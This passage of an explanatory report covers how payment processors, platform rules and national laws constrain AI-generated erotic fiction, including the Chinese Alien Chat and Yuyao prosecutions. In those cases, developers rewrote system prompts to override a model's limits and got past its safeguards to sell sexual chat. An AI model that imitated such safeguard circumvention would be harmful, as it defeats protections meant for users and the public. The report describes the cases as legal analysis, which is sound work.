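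The policy also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of their content generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the site can remove content or close accounts, and users who disagree can complain to the company or ask a certified outside body to settle the dispute.

GitHub's written rules are stricter. They bar pornography and graphic depictions of sexual acts, including written ones, with some room for art and education. But a roleplay program's code doesn't have to contain any sexual content, which may be why GitHub still hosted the 92 adult programs in the study.

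Roleplay services vary more in what they allow. Janitor AI, which led OpenRouter's list of roleplay apps, allows sexual roleplay between adult characters but bans sexual content about minors, while Character.AI bans all graphic sex. SillyTavern is a program that people install themselves, so the rules are those of the model or service they connect to it.

### The payment companies step in

A site that takes cards usually deals with a payment processor, such as Stripe or PayPal. The processor and its bank have to follow the rules of the card networks, Visa and Mastercard. Any of these companies can stop the site from taking cards, and the site may never speak to the company whose rule is at issue.

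In 2025, several sites had to change their content under pressure from payment companies. Civitai says it received an ultimatum in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to process payments. It first tried narrower limits, banning depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and stopping people from earning money on images of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These limits didn't satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday, but the processor left a day early without warning.

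Civitai then banned all models of real people. The article *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company as saying that possible new payment partners required the change within the week. The number of users buying the site's internal currency still fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October Civitai (2025) launched a separate site without adult content, where people can pay by card. The original site kept its adult material but did not accept ordinary card payments.

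Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site described the change as temporary and blamed payment processors.

In a dispute unrelated to AI, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, urged payment companies in July 2025 to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam added a rule against content that might break its payment companies' standards, and removed many adult games. Itch.io, a store for independent games and other digital works, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them. These included books and text games. It later restored the free works to search but had to look for a payment processor willing to handle the paid ones.

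Mastercard denied that it had required any restrictions on games. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to payment processors, not to Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a card network can write a vague rule, a processor can apply it cautiously, and a store can remove more than either asked for. A removed game's author then can't find a company that accepts responsibility for the decision.

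### The case for payment pressure

Payment companies can act faster than courts and regulators, and when a site profits from material that injures real people, cutting off the profit gives it a strong reason to change. Civitai banned models of real people within about a week of losing its payment processor, although 404 Media had been reporting on the misuse of such models for much longer. After a New York Times column about abuse videos in December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Pornhub, and within days the site had taken down millions of videos from unverified uploaders.

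404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* opposes the action against itch.io but accepts that people were using some of the Civitai models to cause harm.

The companies also have legal reasons to be careful. On 9 July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must face the allegation that it knew about and profited from child abuse material on Pornhub (McGrady 2026, *Court*). The plaintiff, Serena Fleites, was in her early teens when the abuse began. The ruling doesn't establish that Visa did anything wrong. The judge dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company (Law360, *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*).

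A lawsuit like this gives processors a reason to drop lawful customers too. Suppose a site earns a processor $200,000 a year in fees, and there is a 1% chance each year that it will lead to a $50 million judgement against the processor. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the processor is better off without the site even if nearly everything on it is legal.

### The case against it

For the same reason, better moderation may not be enough for a site to keep its payment processor. Civitai writes that the processors wanted adult content removed, however well the site moderated it. This is only Civitai's account of private talks, but it fits what happened, since the site lost its processor even after a first round of bans.

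The damage to lawful work is easiest to see on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists and writers for illustrations, comics and novels. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (V, 2026) reports that the site suspended posts in September 2026, citing a notice from its payment processor. Some posts were three or four years old. The reasons often involved tags such as "brainwashing" and "kidnapping". One artist had a comic suspended for excessive violence although it showed no blood, and suspected that the words "organs" and "corpse" in its description were the cause. Another found that changing the title or tags was sometimes enough to get a post approved.

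These are the artists' guesses about how the screening works. If they are right, the screening is as crude as AI Dungeon's 2021 filter and does little to separate harmful material from harmless. A novelist could lose her income from the lighthouse story because she tagged it "murder, corpse", while someone with a much crueller story could keep theirs by choosing blander tags.

Small creators can lose access to payments for a long time. In October 2026 the makers of a successful adult game on Steam told Japanese lawmakers and financial officials that banks had refused them accounts. 松本 (2026), in *成人向けヒット作『ループトレイン』制作サークル、Steamのデバンキングや口座開設拒否の問題を議員・金融庁関係者に解説*, reports that they once went about a year and a half without receiving their overseas earnings. Creators in this position can owe tax on money they haven't received.

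Creators whose work a payment processor objects to may also have nowhere to appeal. An artist on pixivFANBOX can ask the site to review a post, but has no contract with the processor that objected to it. By contrast, a user whose model Hugging Face removes can write to a complaints address and go to an outside body.

American officials have begun to object to payment companies refusing lawful customers. In March 2026 the head of the FTC, the consumer regulator, wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about customers who had lost services because of their political or religious views. The letters cite a presidential order of August 2025 that also covers people in lawful industries, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026). A publisher of erotica could point to that part of the order, but the letters don't raise adult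 content as a concern.

### How far the pressure reaches

Payment companies have the most power over services that charge for access. They could make it hard for a roleplay site with thousands of subscribers to operate. Offering only text gives such a site limited protection, since Stripe's list of restricted businesses has included sexual literature as well as images. Payment companies have almost no power over a hobbyist who uploads a free model or a novelist who runs it at home. Strict payment rules, like strict company rules, may therefore push some adults to home models, though Civitai's figures don't show where its lost buyers went.

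Payment companies could reach free models indirectly by threatening to stop processing payments for Hugging Face, which hosts many of them and sells paid accounts and computing power. There is no public sign that they have done so. It would be the most far-reaching step available to them and also the least targeted, because the site hosts more than two million models and very few of them have anything to do with adult fiction.

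A payment processor could act almost as quickly and do less damage if it named the specific items it objects to and the rule they break. It could cut off payment at once for items that involve children or real people who haven't consented, and give the site time to contest the rest. Under this procedure, Civitai would still have had to remove the models of real women within days, and the artist with the bloodless comic could have asked for a person to review it.

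## What does the law permit?

Payment companies and websites can refuse lawful fiction, so their decisions don't reliably show what the law permits. In the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada, a writer's legal position depends mainly on whether the work is text or an image, what it depicts, and whether anyone publishes it. The choice of model matters much less, and none of the four seems to have made removing a language model's refusals a crime in itself. China is stricter, and its courts have jailed people who bypassed a model's limits to sell erotic chat.

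### Is erotic writing about adults lawful?

American law starts from the First Amendment, which protects nearly all speech from government punishment. Obscenity is one of the few exceptions. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- An average person, applying the standards of the local community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
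- The work describes sexual conduct, of a kind defined in state law, in a patently offensive way.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Suppose a novel about a murder includes brutal, explicit sex scenes. Jurors in a conservative county might find the scenes offensive, but they would have to judge the book as a whole. The Supreme Court also held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that local standards don't decide whether a work has serious value. A file of disconnected sex scenes would be harder to defend than the novel. The murder can't make the book obscene, because the Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that obscenity covers sexual content, not violence.

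The Court ruled on the same day as *Miller* that words alone can be obscene, but American prosecutors have rarely pursued written erotica about adults in recent decades. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who keep obscene material at home, but not those who sell or send it.

The British test is vaguer. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. A publisher can argue in defence that publication serves the public good, for example as literature. The Act doesn't punish private reading or writing, but in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene text to one person in an online chat could count as publishing.

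Long before AI fiction, British prosecutors charged Darryn Walker, a civil servant, over a story he had posted online about the kidnap, rape and murder of the pop group Girls Aloud. They dropped the case in 2009 after an expert concluded that people were unlikely to find the story unless they were looking for such material.

Britain is stricter about images. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide to new pornography offences, explains that since 6 November it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess pornographic images that realistically show strangulation, sex between close relatives, or adults pretending to be under 16. The offences apply only to images of people who appear real, so a novelist can write a sexual scene that she couldn't lawfully illustrate with a realistic picture.

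Canada's Criminal Code makes a publication obscene if a dominant characteristic is the "undue exploitation" of sex, or of sex together with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court held that explicit sex combined with violence will almost always count as undue exploitation, unless a serious artistic purpose requires it. Violent erotica is therefore riskier to publish in Canada than nonviolent erotica.

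The EU has no common rule on pornography for adults, and national laws differ. Germany bans the distribution of pornography that depicts acts of violence, and the ban can apply to text. But in 1990 its Constitutional Court ruled in a case about the erotic novel *Josefine Mutzenbacher* that a pornographic book can also be art, so officials must weigh artistic freedom before restricting such a book.

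### The Alien Chat case

China bans obscene material even for adults. Its Criminal Law punishes people who make, sell or spread such material for profit, but exempts erotic works of artistic value. In 2025 and 2026, courts had to decide how the law applies when a model writes the text.

Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app launched in June 2023, ran on a language model from outside China. The Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports the trial court's findings. The developers had written and revised the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app sends to its model, to overcome the model's moral limits. About 116,000 people registered, and some 24,000 of them paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. Investigators took 12,495 passages of chat from 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 of them (29%) obscene. The obscene passages came from 141 of the 150 users.

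In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and another to eighteen months for making obscene material for profit. Both appealed. In a final ruling on 3 December 2026, a higher court in the city kept both sentences but changed the offence to making and spreading such material for profit, according to 刘 (2026) in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

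Chinese officials had disagreed from the start about what the developers had done. 刘 reports that the police detained one of them for making obscene material, prosecutors charged him with spreading it, and the trial court convicted him of making it. In January 2026, the appeal judges adjourned their first hearing, partly to discuss whether independent experts should explain the technology.

A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, has explained more fully why it considers a developer the maker. The state newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) describes the case in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Six people, led by a former programmer at a large games company, got past a model's safeguards and sold sexual chat with characters, as well as obscene pictures. The service made more than 370,000 still images but earned only about $24,000. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the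 requests. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants real control over the output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

The judge in the Yuyao case said that sentencing should consider whether a service produces material in bulk or on request, and whether the material circulates publicly or stays in a closed chat. The judge also wanted courts to discount quantities that are high only because a model can produce so much so easily. That would help the operator of a private text service, for whom a few long roleplays could otherwise count as thousands of "items".

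Both groups ran paid services and deliberately defeated the safeguards, so neither case shows how a court would treat someone who writes alone on a home computer. The Yuyao judge said that a model with its filters in place is not itself a criminal tool, which suggests that the original developer isn't responsible for what others do with it.

### Is fiction about minors lawful?

Laws against child abuse images began with photographs, which record a crime against a real child. Countries differ in how far they extend these laws to drawings, realistic generated images and text.

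| | Written sexual fiction about minors | Drawings | Realistic generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crime to distribute if obscene | Crime if obscene | Crime if obscene or if they show a real child |
| United Kingdom | Publishing it can be a crime | Crime to possess if pornographic and obscene | Crime to make or possess |
| Germany | Crime to distribute | Crime to distribute | Crime to possess |
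| Canada | Crime even to possess, with exceptions | Crime to possess, with exceptions | Crime to possess |
| China | Crime to sell or spread if obscene | Crime to sell or spread if obscene | Crime to sell or spread if obscene |

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because such images can be made without involving a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, including drawings and cartoons. That law doesn't cover text, but the general obscenity laws do. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of Thomas Arthur, a Texan who had run a paid website of stories about the sexual abuse of children.

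American law is less settled on what people may keep at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge that a man had possessed obscene AI-generated images of minors. He still faced charges of making and distributing them, and the government appealed the dismissal.

Britain has no general ban on possessing fictional text of this kind. It does ban possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning advice or guidance on abusing children, and a story that worked as instructions could fall under that ban. Realistic AI images of the same kind are illegal to create or possess.

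Canada's definition of child pornography explicitly includes writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. The law also provides a defence for works with a legitimate artistic purpose. Yvan Godbout, a Quebec horror novelist, still stood trial over a scene in which a father abuses his daughter. In 2020 a judge acquitted him and ruled parts of the definition unconstitutional, but that ruling doesn't bind courts in other provinces.

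Godbout's case shows that a broad law can harm even a writer who wins. A novel that mentions the lighthouse keeper's childhood abuse but has no sexual scene should be legal in all of these countries, though a prosecutor who sees one passage out of context may not recognize that at first.

### Must a service check its users' ages?

Texas requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

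The justices disagreed about how strong a justification the law needed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking age is an ordinary way to do it, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Texas therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law directly burdens adults who want to read lawful speech, so Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. She accepted that Texas might be able to show this. Many other states have similar laws, which are now much easier to defend.

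The ruling concerned ordinary pornography sites, and it isn't clear how the Texas law applies to written roleplay. The law refers to "descriptions" of sexual displays or depictions, which may or may not include prose. If prose counts, a site with 1,000 public stories would have to check ages once 334 of them were harmful to minors. The share of harmful stories can't be calculated for a chatbot whose stories don't exist until a user starts typing.

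California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

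SB 243 does not itself require age checks, and its extra duties begin only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, so companies have little reason to find out. Its sexual content rule for minors covers only images and statements telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so a chatbot could write an explicit story for a 15-year-old without breaking the rule.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required pornography services to use highly effective age checks since July 2025. Sites that offer only written erotica are exempt because the Act's definition of pornography for this purpose excludes text-only content. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that the Act regulates search services and services where users share content with one another, and that a standalone chatbot is not clearly either.

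The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close that gap by amending the Online Safety Act. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they produce draft rules first. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on its proposals, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The new power covers illegal content, and AI services that people use to commit certain serious offences, so it does not obviously let ministers impose age checks on lawful erotic text.

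In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for pornography. Data protection law can also apply to companion chatbots. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to verify users' ages. Canada's bill S-209, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require age checks for pornography, which it defines as visual material. China bans obscene material for adults too, so age checks wouldn't make a sexual chatbot legal there.

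These rules apply to services. When an adult runs a model at home, there is no operator to check anyone's age.

### Who is responsible for an open-weight model?

Courts will usually consider the user's liability first, because the user decides what to ask for and what to publish. The company that trained the model, the hobbyist who altered it and the site that hosts it are less directly involved in producing the text, and the law treats each of them differently.

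**The original developer.** No court seems to have held the developer of an open-weight language model liable for text generated by a copy that someone else had altered. The best-known American case against a chatbot company, Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, concerned a service the company ran itself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the lawsuit proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case later settled, so no appeal court will review that decision. A company that only publishes weights has a stronger defence, since it can't see or stop what users do.

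The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy, with lighter duties for many open-source releases. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on such duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations.

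Hobbyists are nowhere near this. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 24-billion-parameter model on one pass through the 25 million tokens used for PaintedFantasy v4.1 takes 6 × 24 billion × 25 million, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸, operations. The threshold is about 9,000 times higher. Because it is based on computation rather than danger, a modification that removes every refusal but takes little computation doesn't trigger the rule.

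The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business. A hobbyist who gives a model away should normally be exempt, while a company that sells access to the same model would not be.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over what other people upload, but not from federal criminal law. EU law protects a host that doesn't know about illegal material, as long as it removes the material promptly after learning of it. Hugging Face's decision to act on reports makes sense under both systems.

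### Offences aimed at tools

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence to make or supply tools for producing child sexual abuse images (section 72) or fake intimate images of real people (section 99).

| | Child abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying one | Crime | Crime |
| Possessing one | Crime | Not covered |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
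| Main defence | A possessor or supplier did not know or suspect what it was | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images |
| Status | Not yet in force in August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Both offences cover programs and "information in electronic form", which must include a model's weights. Neither applies to a host that didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly after finding out.

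The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the child abuse image offence is aimed at people who optimise models to produce these images, not at AI developers. It describes a web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. The Act itself covers only a tool "made or adapted" for producing such images, so an ordinary image model that someone could misuse should fall outside it.

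The offence on fake intimate images could cause more difficulty for developers of open-weight image models. A court must decide whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use. An undressing app plainly meets this test. The developer of a general model can argue that the model doesn't, or that its safeguards amounted to all reasonable steps to prevent such use. But the safeguards argument is weaker for published weights, because the developer can no longer update them.

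Neither offence covers a model for writing fiction, however extreme its stories, because both require images. But both also cover tools for "facilitating" the creation of those images, so a text model trained specifically to write instructions for an illegal image generator might count as such a tool.

A broader offence could also cover text. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the law firm RPC expected the government to resist this in the House of Commons because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists a chatbot offence in the final Act. Anyone planning to offer roleplay in Britain would need legal advice on whether such an offence applies and what content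 it covers.

Other new laws punish the person who makes or shares an image. Section 138 of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act made it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. It took effect on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Neither law covers a written story about a real woman. She may still be able to sue for defamation if readers would take the story as fact, or report harassment if the writer keeps sending it to her.

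### From private draft to published book

Suppose an adult downloads a modified model, runs it offline and uses it to write a violent erotic novel about a lighthouse keeper and his lover. Both characters are adults, and neither is based on a real person.

The draft is lawful in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada while it stays on the writer's computer. Chinese criminal law targets people who profit from obscene material or spread it, so a private draft is unlikely to lead to prosecution there. Using a modified model does not change any of this.

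Publication changes the position, because the writer is now responsible for the text whether or not a model wrote it.

| Country | Is it lawful to publish the novel? |
|---|---|
| United States | Very probably, if the book as a whole has serious literary value |
| United Kingdom | Probably, though a prosecutor could bring an obscenity case and the writer might have to argue public good |
| Germany | Uncertain, because of the ban on violent pornography, unless its artistic value prevails |
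| Canada | Uncertain, because the book combines explicit sex with violence, unless its artistic purpose justifies this |
| China | Probably not, and a writer who sells it risks prison |

Writers in China risk prison for erotic fiction even when they write it without AI. In 2018 a court in Anhui province sentenced a novelist known as Tianyi to ten and a half years in prison for making and selling obscene material, after she sold about 7,000 copies of an erotic novel about two men.

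Publishing online can also expose a writer to the obscenity standards of distant communities. In 1996 an American appeals court upheld the obscenity convictions of a Californian couple whose members-only computer bulletin board had supplied explicit images to a customer in Tennessee. The jury there had applied its own community's standards. The case involved images, but the *Miller* test also applies community standards to text, and a writer who sells through a large bookstore can't easily choose which communities the work reaches.

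Small changes to the facts can matter more legally than the choice of model. If the lover were 16, the writer could face prosecution in Canada before showing the draft to anyone. The *Sharpe* exception covers private material that the accused created alone, and no court seems to have decided whether a story written with a language model meets that condition.
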